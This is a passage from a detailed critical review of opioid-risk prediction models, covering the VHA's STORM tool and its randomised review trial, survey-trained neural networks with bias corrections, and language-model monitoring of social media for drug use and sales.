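
The developers combined overdoses with suicide-related events because clinicians can find it hard to tell them apart. Ward, Weeda and colleagues (2021) argue in *Advanced models for improved prediction of opioid-related overdose and suicide events* that this loses information, because a factor may be strongly linked to one outcome and hardly at all to the other. Combining them also makes the score harder to use, because a doctor who sees a risk of 20% can't tell from the number alone whether the patient more urgently needs naloxone or a suicide safety plan.

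Ward and colleagues used data from 2014 to 2019 to build a model that predicts the two outcomes separately. It had a C statistic of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for a modified version of STORM tested on the same data. Its 100,000 highest scores accounted for 72% of suicide-related events, compared with 49.7% for the modified STORM. The new model also used more inputs, including urine tests and depression screening, so separating the outcomes may explain only part of the improvement.

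The choice of training population has become a bigger problem as the drug supply has changed. Ward and colleagues cite research showing that 54% of veterans who died of an overdose in 2010 had received a prescription opioid in the previous 90 days, compared with only 26% in 2016. STORM also covers patients in treatment for OUD, but a veteran who buys fentanyl and has neither a prescription nor a diagnosis gets no score. The VHA has also cut the number of patients it prescribes opioids, from 874,897 in 2012 to 288,820 in 2023, according to U.S. Medicine's *Trend Continues With 16% Drop Since 2020*. The patients who still receive opioids probably differ in many ways from those who received them in 2010.

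In a 2023 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (JAMIA), McElfresh and colleagues were less critical of STORM than of NarxCare. STORM had undergone both technical validation, which checks a model's predictions, and clinical validation, which checks how using the model affects patients. Its developers had defined its purpose in advance and tested it on nearly all the VHA patients it was meant for. But McElfresh and colleagues also wrote that the VHA had updated the model only once, with data from 2014 and 2015, and that it predicted less well for older, female and non-white veterans. They called for a new evaluation on recent data.

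AHRQ had described the model a year earlier as "recalibrated periodically", which is hard to reconcile with a single update. Several of the critics worked for the Department of Veterans Affairs, and one, Elizabeth Oliva (not the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva), had helped develop STORM. These ties make their admission of STORM's weaknesses more credible, but they make their favourable comparison of it with a commercial product slightly less credible.

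*Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among Veterans* (2023) examined 84,473 patients with predicted risks between 4.20% and 6.09%. Among patients with similar scores, Black patients were less likely than White patients to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event within six months. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were also less likely to die, partly because of age differences between the groups. Missing records could explain the difference in recorded events but are unlikely to explain the difference in deaths.

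A single cut-off would therefore select some Black patients whose real risk is lower than that of White patients with the same score. As with the clinic models, which group loses out depends on whether flagged patients get extra care or are refused painkillers.

### A randomised trial of the review requirement

The VHA tested the requirement by extending it to more patients in stages. All 140 medical centres started in April 2018 by reviewing patients with scores in the top 1%. The VHA then widened the "very high" category to the top 5%, meaning predicted risks above 6.09%. A randomly chosen half of the centres switched in February 2019 and the rest in August. In this design, called a *stepped-wedge* trial, every centre eventually gets the policy and only the timing is random.

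Strombotne, Legler and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, studied patients whose risk scores were in the top 5% but not the top 1%. They compared patients at centres that had started requiring reviews for this group with similar patients at centres that had not, following each patient for up to 127 days. The trial could not include patients in the top 1% because they needed a review throughout.

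Both groups had STORM scores, and their average predicted risks were almost identical. The trial therefore measured what happened when the VHA labelled these patients "very high" risk and required a review. It did not test whether STORM picks the right patients, which would require comparing reviews of high scorers with reviews of patients chosen another way, such as by their own doctors.

The control group allows a rough check on calibration. Its average predicted risk was 8.2% a year, or about 2.9% over 127 days. The recorded overdoses and suicide-related events add up to at most 2.6%, which is close, although some patients had a shorter follow-up and some events never reached VHA records.

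The odds ratios in the table are adjusted for month, medical centre and patient characteristics. A ratio below 1 favours the review requirement.

| | Review not required | Review required | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32,197 | 11,845 | |
| Received a review | 4.2% | 29.8% | 5.13 (3.64–7.23) |
| Died of any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.78 (0.65–0.94) |
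| Opioid overdose | 1.02% | 1.01% | 1.18 (0.81–1.73) |
| Suicide-related event | 0.70% | 0.97% | 0.59 (0.33–1.05) |
| Accidental fall | 6.9% | 7.3% | 1.09 (0.92–1.30) |
| Any of nine serious adverse events | 11.5% or 12.2% | 11.5% or 12.2% | 1.00 (0.88–1.13) |

(The paper gives both percentages for the last row. The patient counts beside the 11.5% must be wrong, because they exceed the total for the nine separate events.)

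Serious adverse events, the trial's main outcome, did not fall. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy*, the trial's public registry entry, lists a reduction in opioid-related events as the first hypothesis. Strombotne and colleagues suggest that more recording may have hidden a real reduction, because patients who got a review saw VHA staff more often and staff had more chances to record an overdose or a fall. This is plausible, since the VHA's records capture deaths much more completely than accidents. But the researchers added deaths as an exploratory outcome after the trial had begun, so the finding on deaths needs confirmation more than a planned result would.

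The apparent fall in deaths also depends entirely on the statistical adjustment, because the raw death rates were nearly equal. A stepped-wedge trial needs some adjustment, since most of the control data come from earlier months. Many control patients also joined on the first day, when everyone already in the risk range entered at once. Later patients joined as their scores rose, perhaps after a hospital stay, and may have been sicker. Follow-up ended early for control patients whose centres switched to the policy, which left less time for the study to record their deaths. These differences could make the policy look less effective in the raw comparison than it was, but the adjusted result is reliable only if the model corrects for them properly.

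### Why might fewer patients have died?

The reviews themselves can't easily account for a fall this large. About 67 of every 1,000 control patients died. An odds ratio of 0.78 would reduce that to about 53, or 14 fewer deaths. But the requirement led to only about 256 extra reviews per 1,000 patients. If those 256 patients were at average risk, about 17 of them would have died without a review, so the reviews would have had to prevent 14 of those 17 deaths within four months.

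Strombotne and colleagues compare the size of the effect to that of common heart medicines. The true effect is probably smaller. The weak end of the confidence interval, about four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, is far more plausible.

The "very high" label may also have helped patients who never got a review. It appeared on the dashboard at every centre that had switched, and a doctor who noticed it might have called the patient or booked an earlier appointment. The trial can't separate the effect of this extra attention from that of the reviews, because the VHA introduced the label and the reviews at the same time.

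Threatening centres with oversight seems to have added no benefit. The VHA had also randomly chosen half of its centres to receive a warning that they would face oversight and outside coaching if they completed fewer than 97% of their required reviews within six months. *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool* (Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) found no effect of the warning on deaths or adverse events. Patients at the centres without the warning were more likely to get a review.

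Better coordination of care is another possible explanation. After adjustment, patients covered by the requirement received an average of half a protective measure more than the others, from a list of ten that includes naloxone, drug screening, addiction treatment and a signed consent form. That difference alone seems too small to cut deaths by a fifth, but a team of several specialists might also have caught problems unrelated to opioids. These patients averaged 58 years of age, nearly a quarter had at least eight other medical conditions, and most of those who died probably died of illness rather than an overdose. The trial paper gives no causes of death that could confirm this.

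The best evidence about how care changed concerns prescribing. Li, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, analysed the 10,685 trial patients on long-term opioid therapy. The review requirement reduced the share who stopped opioids by 11.2 percentage points and the share who died by 3.3 points. Critics of NarxCare fear the opposite effect. Team review seems to have made doctors less likely to end a flagged patient's prescription, possibly because colleagues shared responsibility for continuing it.

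Changed prescribing probably explains only part of the difference in deaths. In every 1,000 of these patients, 112 fewer stopped opioids and 33 fewer died. If continued prescriptions had prevented all 33 deaths, stopping would have to kill about three in ten of those 112 patients, yet only 9.5% of the whole group died. Some patients may also have stopped filling their usual prescriptions because they were already dying. Still, a lower rate of abrupt stopping is the most specific explanation the trial supports, and it fits earlier research on the dangers of stopping abruptly.

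### More deaths after a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder

Another analysis of the same trial found harm. Auty, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*, studied 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with OUD during the trial. Patients diagnosed at centres with the wider review requirement had 1.74 times the odds of dying within 90 days as those diagnosed at other centres (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87). Since 1.4% of all these patients died, this would mean roughly 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with 11 at the other centres. Serious adverse events again showed no clear change.

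The researchers grouped patients by where they received the diagnosis, regardless of their STORM scores, so some of the patients who died may never have had a flag or a review. The extra reviews may have taken staff time away from addiction care. Strombotne and colleagues report that the expansion strained clinicians at many centres.

A more worrying possibility is that losing opioids contributed to the deaths. Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none afterwards, the odds of death were 5.87 times as high as among control patients. In a commentary on the study, *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, physician Darius Rastegar suggests that rapid tapering and limited support for newly diagnosed patients may have contributed.

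The 5.87 estimate is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 1.85 to 18.58, and the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the main result. They also defined the group by what happened after diagnosis, so it includes anyone who died before they could fill another prescription. The evidence for the overall increase in deaths is stronger. It is somewhat weaker statistically than the evidence for the reduction that Strombotne and colleagues found, but it comes from the same trial and also rests on adjusted figures. Anyone who cites the trial as proof that reviews save lives should also take the deaths in this group seriously.

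## Models built on national drug-use surveys

Medical records show opioid use disorder (OUD) only in people whom a clinician has diagnosed. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH), which the US government has run since 1971, asks a sample of the general population about drug use, health, work and income. It also asks about symptoms of addiction, so researchers can identify OUD in people who have never told a doctor about their drug use. Researchers have used the public data to train models that identify people with OUD.

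SAMHSA (2026), which runs the survey, estimates from the 2025 results that 4.0 million people aged 12 or older had opioid use disorder and that 15.7% of them received medication for it. Of the 47.2 million people who needed treatment for alcohol or drug use, 84% did not receive it. Among those who felt they needed treatment but didn't get it, 41% worried about what others would think or say.

### Training a neural network on survey answers

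For *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction* (2024), Yaseliani, Noor-E-Alam and Hasan trained neural networks on the 2020 survey. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the weights in those calculations until the output fits known cases. Of the 32,893 people in the data, 207 (0.63%) had opioid use disorder (OUD). The researchers also write that 46% had OUD, but that is the share of men in the sample.

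The researchers chose 26 of the survey's 2,892 variables as inputs. Five were social: sex, race, marital status, whether the person earned less than $20,000 a year and whether they worked at least 35 hours a week. The rest included use of heroin and of particular prescription opioids, past treatment for alcohol or drugs, depression, body mass index and illnesses such as hepatitis and asthma.

Some of these inputs nearly reveal whether a person has OUD. Nobody develops OUD without using opioids, and people usually enter drug treatment because they already have a problem. The survey also collects each participant's answers in a single interview and draws a new sample each year, so the networks could learn to recognise people who had OUD at the time but not to predict who would develop it later. A high score for someone without OUD means that the person resembles people who have it, which is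 weaker evidence than a forecast based on following patients over time.

The team trained two versions of the network on 80% of the participants and tested them on the other 6,579, who included 41 people with OUD. One version adjusted its weights using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the other used a method called Adam. At the usual cut-off of 50%, the SGD version correctly flagged 9 of the 41 and wrongly flagged 35 other people, while the Adam version correctly flagged 29 and wrongly flagged 175.

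### Measuring and correcting the bias

Yaseliani and colleagues used a fairness standard called *equalised odds*, which requires a model to have the same recall (sensitivity) and the same specificity in both groups. They measured bias by adding the two gaps together:

bias = |recall in group A − recall in group B| + |specificity in group A − specificity in group B|

For example, the Adam version identified 57.1% of the men with OUD and 77.8% of the women, a gap of 20.6 points. Specificity differed by 0.7 points, and adding the two gaps gives a bias for sex of 21.3 points.

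To reduce the bias, the researchers tried every cut-off from 0% to 100% in steps of 0.1. They discarded any that gave an overall recall below 70% or an accuracy below 50%, and from the rest kept the one with the smallest bias. They repeated the search for each social characteristic. Thompson and colleagues had in effect given Black patients a lower cut-off than White patients, but here both groups share the same one.

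| Groups compared | SGD, before | SGD, after | Adam, before | Adam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 22.7 | 1.1 | 21.3 | 4.4 |
| Black and White people | 28.1 | 26.6 | 46.6 | 5.0 |
| Income under $20,000 and others | 29.9 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| Working 35 hours or more and others | 14.4 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| Never married and others | 3.1 | 3.7 | 10.4 | 1.5 |

The largest improvement, for race in the Adam version, depends on the only three Black participants in the test set who had OUD. The network identified one of them before the correction and all three afterwards, while the number of White participants with OUD it identified rose from 23 to 28 out of 29. If it had identified one more Black participant with OUD before the correction, the initial gap in recall would have been 13 percentage points instead of 46. The share of Black participants without OUD whom it wrongly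 flagged also rose, from 2.3% to 11.4%.

The method can compare only two groups at a time, so the race figures leave out the quarter of participants who were neither Black nor White. The researchers also seem to have chosen the cut-offs using the same test set they used for the reported results. If so, the bias would probably be larger in new data.

### A vote that reduces to one cut-off

Each characteristic has its own cut-off, so the same person can be above one and below another. Yaseliani and colleagues resolve this with a weighted vote. Each cut-off's weight is its share of the total bias before correction, and the program flags a person if the cut-offs they exceed make up more than half the total weight.

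| Adam version | Marital status | Race | Sex | Work | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.6% | 5.9% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 45.6% |
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

All five votes depend on the same score, however, so the correction has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for everyone from 50% to 5.9%. A person who scores 3% gets only the marital-status vote, worth 0.10. A person who scores 6% also gets the race vote, which brings the total to 0.55 and triggers a flag. The other three cut-offs never change the outcome.

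The vote therefore doesn't balance the five kinds of bias, which is what its designers wanted it to do. In the SGD version it reduces to a cut-off of 18.4%, at which the bias between Black and White participants was still 26.6. The researchers report only overall results for the vote, not results by group.

With the Adam version, which the researchers preferred, the vote had a recall of 92.7% and an accuracy of 90.2%. It correctly flagged 38 of the 41 people with OUD, nine more than before, but false alarms rose from 175 to about 640, an increase of about 52 for each additional person correctly flagged.

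### What 100% recall and 73% accuracy mean

The study's highest recall came from a second experiment, in which the researchers matched each person with OUD to 158 people without it of similar sex, race, income and other characteristics. This required 32,706 people without OUD, 20 more than the survey had, so some must have appeared more than once. On the matched data, the vote with the SGD version had 100% recall and 73.2% accuracy. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

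| | OUD | No OUD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 1,764 | 1,805 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 4,778 | 4,778 |
| Total | 41 | 6,542 | 6,583 |

The program found everyone with OUD by flagging more than a quarter of the sample. Of the people it flagged, 2.3% had OUD, or 43 wrong flags for each right one. A program that flagged nobody would have been 99.4% accurate. A low score was more informative, since none of the 4,778 unflagged people had OUD. But the sample included only 41 people with OUD, too few to establish that the program never misses anyone. A model that caught 93% of cases on average would catch all 41 about one time in 20.

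SAMHSA's national estimate of OUD prevalence for 2025 is higher, at about 1.4% of people aged 12 or older. With the same recall and specificity, that rate would raise the PPV to about 5%, but screening the whole population would still wrongly flag roughly 77 million people.

Yaseliani and colleagues argue that the low PPV is acceptable because a missed case can delay treatment, while a false alarm leads only to more tests or a follow-up. As with the clinic models, this defence fails if doctors respond to a flag by refusing pain relief.

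### Who and what the survey leaves out

NSDUH covers households, shelters, student dormitories and halfway houses. According to SAMHSA's *Key Substance Use and Mental Health Indicators in the United States* (2025), it excludes homeless people who are not in shelters, people in jails and other institutions, and active-duty military personnel. The survey can be taken only in English or Spanish. Yaseliani and colleagues acknowledge that people who have been in prison or homeless often have higher rates of addiction and may be under-represented. Good test results on NSDUH participants are weak evidence that a model would work for these groups.

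The survey's overall response rate in 2024 was 11.3%, and those who respond may hide their drug use. SAMHSA's *Results from the 2024 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* notes that people who answer online tend to report less drug use than those interviewed in person, a difference that statistical weighting only partly removes. A participant who conceals OUD enters the training data as someone without it, so the model is trained on a wrong label.

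The 2020 survey also did not ask about illegally made fentanyl, so the networks' fentanyl input refers to the prescription medicine. SAMHSA added a question about illegally made fentanyl in 2022, but this only partly fixed the problem. Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact* points out that interviewers ask it after the questions on addiction, so the OUD figures miss anyone whose disorder involves only illegally made fentanyl.

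SAMHSA estimates that 0.3% of people aged 12 or older used illegally made fentanyl in 2025. It had called the previous year's estimate of 0.2% "almost certainly an underestimate". *Comparison of heroin and fentanyl use in US nationally representative surveys* notes that the 2022 survey found twice as many heroin users as fentanyl users, although other data showed fentanyl replacing heroin. In the online survey of 1,515 adults described in *Estimates of Illicit Opioid Use in the US* (Powell and Jacobson, 2025), 7.5% reported using illegally made fentanyl in the past year, 25 times the NSDUH rate for 2022.

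The online figure may be too high, since it would mean about 20 million adult users. About a third of the people who started Powell and Jacobson's survey failed an attention check and were removed. If even a few careless respondents passed, they could greatly inflate the estimate for such a rare behaviour. The true rate probably lies between the two surveys' estimates.

### Applying a model to a different group

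In *Predicting Opioid Use Outcomes in Minoritized Communities*, Goyal, Parekh and colleagues (2023) tested how a model trained on one group performs on another. They used interviews from 2014 and 2015 with 539 New Yorkers aged 18 to 29 who had recently used heroin or taken prescription opioids for non-medical reasons. Participants recruited other drug users they knew, which helped the researchers reach people a household survey would miss. About a quarter of the sample was homeless.

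The researchers trained four types of model to identify who had injected drugs in the past three months and who had ever been in drug treatment. They first trained and tested the models on random parts of the whole sample. They then trained the models only on men and tested them on women, and trained them only on non-Latino participants and tested them on Latino participants. The table shows the best average precision in each test. Average precision summarises PPV across all possible cut-offs, and random guessing scores about the outcome's base rate.

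| | Random parts of the sample | Men to women | Non-Latino to Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected drugs in past three months | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Ever in drug treatment | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that precision fell across the minority groups, but for women it fell only when predicting injection. The drop was larger for Latino participants, possibly because a model trained mainly on white drug users learned warning signs that mattered less for Latino users. White participants were more likely to use heroin and had longer histories of opioid use, while prescription opioids had reached young Latino people's social circles more recently.

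Part of the drop may reflect different base rates. If fewer Latino participants injected drugs, average precision would fall even if the model ranked them as well as it ranked other participants. Accuracy in predicting injection was 84% in the random test and 83% for Latino participants. A better comparison would also have tested models trained on Latino participants, but there were only 154 of them. With 42 Black participants in the sample, the researchers did not attempt the same test by race.

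### How a correlation becomes a label

A survey can show that two things tend to occur together, but a score built on that pattern is used as if the pattern were a fact about one person. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier model that Wadekar trained on NSDUH data. Its dominant predictor of OUD in adults was cannabis use before age 18. Early use helped the model separate adults with OUD from adults without it, but that doesn't show that cannabis caused the disorder, because family trouble or friends who use drugs could lead to both.

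Most people who use cannabis do not have OUD. About 61.6 million people used it in 2025, according to SAMHSA, so even if all 4.0 million people with OUD were among them, they would make up only 6.5% of users. Early use is less common and probably a stronger sign of OUD, but about 912,000 adolescents tried cannabis for the first time in 2024. Counting early use would also raise their scores permanently, because the age at which they started can't change.

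Poverty can become a label in the same way. In the data that Yaseliani and colleagues used, 1.3% of people with incomes under $20,000 had OUD, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Low income therefore helps a model predict OUD, even though almost 99% of the low-income participants did not have the disorder. Some of those who did may have lost their jobs because of addiction, in which case their low income was a result of OUD rather than an early sign of it.

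The survey's categories can also sound worse than the behaviour they describe. SAMHSA counts taking more of a prescribed painkiller than directed as "misuse", even when the purpose is to relieve pain. Among people who misused painkillers in 2024, 70% said their main reason the most recent time was physical pain, and 9% said it was to feel good or get high. Goyal and colleagues mention another NSDUH model that predicts opioid misuse among adolescents. A school or insurer that saw the model's output could easily mistake a teenager who took an extra pill after surgery for one with an addiction.

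The published survey data are anonymous, and federal law allows their use only for statistics. To score an individual, a clinic or insurer would have to ask the same questions or substitute records such as prescriptions. People have more reason to lie to a doctor who controls their painkillers than to a survey interviewer, and prescription records don't show heroin use. Either way, the model's inputs would differ from the data it was trained on, so its published accuracy might not hold.

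### Staff cuts and the survey's future

The Trump administration laid off the entire 17-member team responsible for NSDUH in 2025, according to ABC News' *Federal survey shows promising trends for youth mental health and drug use* (2026). Jennifer Hoenig, the laid-off director, warned in the Springfield News-Sun's *Health department layoffs mean that data on drug use and mental health* that the 2024 results could go unused without experienced analysts. SAMHSA still published those results in July 2025. It laid off another 100 to 150 workers that October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Cuts Staff at Key Mental Health Agency* (2025), but released the 2025 results on 27 July 2026, earlier in the year than ever before.

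The survey has therefore continued, but on a smaller scale. Filter reports 60,447 interviews for 2025, down from 70,241 the year before. Nobody has shown that the layoffs caused the drop, but smaller samples make estimates for minority groups less reliable. According to its *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, SAMHSA plans to publish state estimates by early 2027 and more local ones that summer. Health departments can use these estimates to decide where to add treatment places without scoring any individual, and researchers can use the survey to check police data, as they did in Oakland.

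Researchers who still want to build individual models can now get more data. SAMHSA changed its methods, so it advises against combining the new results with those from 2020 or earlier, but it allows researchers to pool most results from 2021 to 2025. Five years of interviews would give them about ten times as many participants as Yaseliani and colleagues had. At the 2020 rate, the pooled sample would include roughly 170 Black people with OUD instead of 17, enough for a meaningful test of racial bias.

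## Monitoring social media for drug use and drug sales

The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction (CCSA), a federally funded organisation, is building a program that searches the internet for signs of new and dangerous drugs. Such drugs are slow to show up in surveys, but someone who takes one may describe it online the same day.

CCSA's *AI Early Warning Tool* describes a project with York University and the University of Toronto that will use language models to scan online platforms, news media and public websites. The models will filter out irrelevant material and identify new substances, trends and events. Public health and community organisations will see the results on a dashboard with maps. In July 2026 the tool was still in development, and CCSA gave no accuracy figures for it. CCSA's *Data Trends* describes a narrower tool that displays relevant posts from X (formerly Twitter)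 in real time.

*Automating Detection of Drug-Related Harms on Social Media* (Fisher, 2023) describes an earlier pilot, carried out with CCSA staff, that is the closest thing to a published test. The pilot used the Twitter accounts of 145 police and public health bodies, not those of people who use drugs. Fisher collected 40,393 tweets from late 2021 and used keyword lists to discard about nine in ten. Three experts read the rest and marked those that reported drug seizures, drug alerts and similar events. A language model that had not been trained on the experts' choices then sorted the same tweets under labels such as "drug arrest" and "drug discovery".

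| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the model | 392 | 192 | 584 |
| Discarded by the model | 72 | 3,090 | 3,162 |
| Total | 464 | 3,282 | 3,746 |

The model had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 94.1% by the usual definitions of those terms, which Fisher swaps. Its positive predictive value was 67%. The model missed 72 tweets, or 16% of the relevant tweets. Fisher calls this loss negligible, but any one of those tweets could have been the first warning of a new drug. The true loss may be larger, since the experts never read the tweets that the keyword lists had discarded.

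A false alarm in the pilot took an analyst a few seconds to check and harmed nobody, because the accounts belonged to public bodies. But to find a drug before the authorities do, a program would have to read what private individuals write. It would then matter more who sees the results, and Fisher lists law enforcement among the users of such warnings.

### How software sorts the posts

Researchers first collect posts, through a platform's data feed or by copying its web pages, and usually keep those that contain a drug name or slang term. *Using Twitter to Surveil the Opioid Epidemic in North Carolina* shows how this worked before language models. The team took street names from a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) list and dropped posts in which an ambiguous word such as "China" appeared without another drug term. They also dropped posts containing "buy" or "sell" as probable advertising,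 which would have removed posts by people describing their own heroin purchases.

Slang is the main difficulty in monitoring social media for drug use and sales. "Smack" can mean heroin or a slap, and "fenty" can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of tweets from September 2022. About 7% of the tweets containing "fenty" were about opioids, compared with 0.5% of those containing "smack". The researchers then used four language models to classify each tweet from its context. The table shows the results for "smack".

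| | Tweets flagged | Correct flags | Opioid tweets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tweet with the word | 5,895 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 32 | 23 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 25 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 25 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 27 | 1 |

The table counts a flag as wrong if the human labeller was unsure about the tweet. All five of GPT-5's wrong flags were of this kind, but Gemini also flagged 20 tweets that the labeller had judged unrelated to opioids.

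In a second test, on tweets not filtered by keyword, only 5% of those matching the DEA's list were about opioids. The language models found 69% to 97% of the opioid tweets, while the best word list found 39%. These recall figures are probably too high, because the researchers checked every tweet that GPT-4 flagged but only a small sample of those it rejected.

To imitate new slang, Carpenter and colleagues replaced drug terms with the names of Pokémon characters. The models still recognised 59% of the opioid tweets on average, and 98% of their flags were correct. But half the tweets in this test were about opioids, so the models had far fewer chances to raise false alarms than they would on a real platform.

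A post correctly labeled "opioid-related" may reveal little about its writer, because the label covers both an official's statement about fighting fentanyl and a joke about heroin. *Monitoring Opioid-Related Social Media Chatter Using Natural Language Processing* (Sidorov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find Reddit posts about misuse, but counted posts about the writer's own misuse together with posts about other people's before comparing the trend with deaths. The combined count may be good enough for tracking a national trend, but it can't show whether a particular writer uses drugs.

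Models have more difficulty identifying a drug's effects. For *Curation and Extraction of Drug-Related Entities from Reddit Platform* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a toxicologist marked the drugs, doses and effects in 6,435 posts. GPT-4 found only 41% of the effects. Newer models may do better, but missing effects is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, because unusual effects may be the first sign that a dealer has mixed something new into a familiar drug.

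### Forecasting deaths from posts

Because Reddit does not publish its users' locations, Smith, Lavertu and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the opioid epidemic via social media discussions*, assumed that people who had posted in exactly one local forum, such as Philadelphia's, lived there. This placed 1,689,039 users in 46 states. The method could assign a tourist who once asked about restaurants to the wrong state, though such errors matter less in national totals.

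The share of these users' comments that mentioned synthetic opioids closely followed CDC's death rates, with a correlation of 0.89. Any two series that rise over the same years will correlate, so the researchers also compared month-to-month changes, and the correlation fell to 0.59. The correlation was strongest with no time lag, so the comments didn't rise before the deaths did. Reddit's advantage is that comments are available immediately, while CDC's figures arrive months late.

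Smith and colleagues tested how much newer data from Reddit improve forecasts of deaths from synthetic opioids. They forecast each month's death rate using CDC data that were six months old, then repeated the forecasts with month-old Reddit data added. The average error fell by 14%, from 0.0287 to 0.0246 deaths per 10,000 people. In a country of 330 million, that reduces the error from about 950 deaths a month to 810.

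The improvement is useful but limited. Reddit data did not significantly improve the forecasts for heroin or for natural and semisynthetic opioids. In 2020 and 2021, deaths rose sharply while the share of comments about opioids levelled off or fell, because people were writing so much about other things. The forecasts were national, so a health department couldn't use them to decide where to send naloxone, and they ended in 2022, before deaths began to fall.

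Local overdose deaths are harder to forecast. *Estimating County-Level Overdose Rates Using Opioid-Related Twitter Data* reports an average prediction of 23.3 deaths per 100,000 people, close to the actual 22.0. But the ratio of predicted to actual deaths ranged from 0.78 to 1.58 among states, so the state with the highest ratio would have prepared for 58% more deaths than it had.

### Finding people who sell drugs

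Software that looks for drug sellers flags individual accounts, so its errors affect particular people. In an early example, *A Machine Learning Approach for the Detection and Characterization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2019) collected 12,857 Instagram posts with drug-related hashtags. They judged 1,228 posts, from 267 users, to be offers to sell, and trained a neural network to recognise the wording. The best version had 98% recall and 94% precision.

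The network would do much worse on Instagram as a whole. Almost 10% of the collected posts were offers to sell, because the researchers had searched for drug hashtags. If only one post in 1,000 were an offer and the error rates stayed the same, about one in eight flagged posts would be an offer. The test was also fairly easy. Each seller had written more than four of the posts on average, and the researchers split the posts at random between training and testing, so the network could have learned a seller's phrasing from some posts and been tested on others by the same seller.

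Li and colleagues suggest that people who sell other goods in language similar to drug dealers' could trigger false alarms. The researchers did not test whether the suspected dealers had drugs because federal law prohibits test purchases, so some may have been running scams.

Newer systems also examine a person's contacts. *LLM-Empowered Class Imbalanced Graph Prompt Learning for Online Drug Trafficking Detection* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that maps how Twitter users follow, reply to and like one another. Because real examples of the people the program looks for are scarce, a language model generates extra ones. Human labellers had classed 3,437 of 28,839 users as "drug trafficking participants". The label covered users who promoted a drug, but also those who bought drugs on Twitter, had many connections to drug-related users, or appeared to suffer from addiction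 or an overdose.

Under these rules, someone who posts about surviving an overdose counts as a trafficking participant, and an outreach worker who often replies to people who use drugs could too. Testing the program against labels based on the same rules can't expose this mistake. Even measured against those labels, the program did poorly, with an F1 score of 0.51 for participants when trained on a tenth of the data. If its precision and recall were equal, about half its flags would be wrong and it would miss about half the participants.

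Ma and colleagues ran the program live on Twitter in January 2025. They warn about biased data and ask users to act responsibly, but they do not discuss what could happen to a person the program wrongly labels.

Other developers classify content instead of people. *A Language Model-Driven Semi-Supervised Ensemble Framework for Illicit Market Detection* (2025) describes a system that sorts material from the dark web, Telegram and Reddit, with an F1 score of 0.93. But it uses email and internet addresses as clues, which investigators could also use to trace individuals.

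### National totals and individual profiles

The data used to produce a national total can also identify people. Smith and colleagues published no usernames and did not analyse individuals, but to produce their totals they had to link each user's comments over many years. Of those users, 258,591 had mentioned an opioid at some point. Whoever holds such a dataset could use it as a list of suspects unless they choose not to or rules prevent it.

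Labelling errors too rare to distort a national trend can still do real harm in a profile of one person. One of Carpenter and colleagues' test tweets referred to a song named after a codeine drink. GPT-4 and Gemini labelled the tweet as opioid-related, while GPT-5 and Claude did not. A few such errors could make a music fan look like a drug user. Slang also varies with dialect, age and region, and Carpenter and colleagues do not report whether the models mislabel some groups' tweets more often than others'.

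Posts about safety and recovery are also easy to misread. Smith and colleagues classed naloxone and two addiction medicines, buprenorphine and naltrexone, as natural and semisynthetic opioids, so a comment urging others to carry naloxone counted as a comment about those opioids. This may partly explain why comments about that group of drugs were the worst predictor of deaths.

*The Use of Natural Language Processing Methods in Reddit*, a review of opioid research, notes that most studies assume the people posting use opioids, although anonymity makes it impossible to establish who they are. Only about 11% of US adults use Reddit, and they are more likely to be young, male and college-educated than the general population. Monitoring Reddit could therefore miss a drug that spread mainly among older people.

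Some researchers still want to identify individual users. *Automated Detection of Substance Use Through Social Mining and its Prediction Ability*, a University of Ottawa thesis, proposes alerting people such as parents or doctors when someone's posts suggest substance use. In its tests, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.89. That score measures agreement with people who labelled the posts, not whether the writers took drugs.

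Carpenter and colleagues argue that no analysis of text can accurately detect whether someone uses opioids, because anything a person posts may be false. They support monitoring whole populations to guide treatment and harm reduction, but strongly oppose using language models to censor, profile or criminalise individuals.

### Consent and the effect of being watched

Researchers rarely ask people for consent to collect their posts. Li and colleagues did not seek consent because the Instagram posts were public. *Detecting Suicide and Self-Harm Discussions Among Opioid Substance Users on Instagram* describes a later project that reused those posts to look for talk of suicide among the sellers and the people they interacted with. The project may have been well meant, but the posters had not agreed to this new use of their posts.

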